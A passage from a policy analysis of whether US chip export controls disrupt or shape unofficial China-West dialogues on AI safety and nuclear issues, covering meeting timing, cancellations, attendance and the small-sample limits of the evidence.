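The timing of meetings also does not show that controls prompt them. ChinaTalk cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. If each met once a year on a random date, the chance of at least one meeting in the 60 days after any given rule would be 88 per cent (1 − (305/365)^12). The dates of the Munich rounds, for instance, depend on the city's security conference, not on the chip rules.

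Controls had a clearer effect on what people discussed. The digital-economy dialogue took up semiconductors within three months of the first chip rules, and Beijing Review (2023) reports that the participants agreed on key principles for semiconductors, data and financial services. The truce of October 2025 was also a response to controls, but officials negotiated it and it did not cover AI safety.

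Other disputes have stopped meetings. The two defence ministries held one official seminar on nuclear issues in April 2008, but the next was postponed over an American arms sale to Taiwan. In 2018 Beijing put off its round of the nuclear meetings over American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its chief, although the Hawaii round went ahead. In 2022 it cut military contacts over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. These disputes concerned Taiwan or the Chinese armed forces directly, and Beijing mostly withdrew serving officials and officers, whom it controls most easily and whose absence is more satisfying as retaliation than that of scholars discussing AI.

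Some cancellations may also have gone unannounced. Organisers have little reason to publicise that their Chinese guests failed to get permission, so a list of meetings that took place will make dialogue look more resilient than it is. Some of the damage is visible only in who attends. Yao writes that after 2017 Chinese participants in the nuclear meetings had more trouble getting visas, several were harassed at American airports, and others became less keen to come.

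Another commentary in China-US Focus argues that the governments' AI talks tend to stall on restrictions and sanctions, which leaves less time and attention for the technology. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) similarly concludes from its current nuclear dialogue with Chinese experts that economic tension can erode communication about nuclear weapons.

Dialogue has had less effect on the competition. No change in a chip or mineral rule can be traced to an unofficial meeting. The digital-economy group asked for such changes directly, but Washington tightened some rules the following year. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told KPBS that she heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" at several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, when the two governments were trading accusations over distillation. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue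 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said in the same report that such talks can gain time and prepare the ground, but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

Eight cases are too few to measure any of these effects. Two are sets of restrictions, not dialogues. The AI dialogues involve the same two governments over the same few years, and some of their claims overlap. Shanahan and Kahl, for instance, come from different series, but both point to the single sentence agreed in Lima. Four conditions, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, more than twice the number of dialogues in the first table, so no comparison can isolate the effect of any one condition. The records are also recent. Historians learned much of what they know about Pugwash from Russian archives opened two decades after the ABM Treaty, and the Chinese and American papers on Lima are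 still closed.
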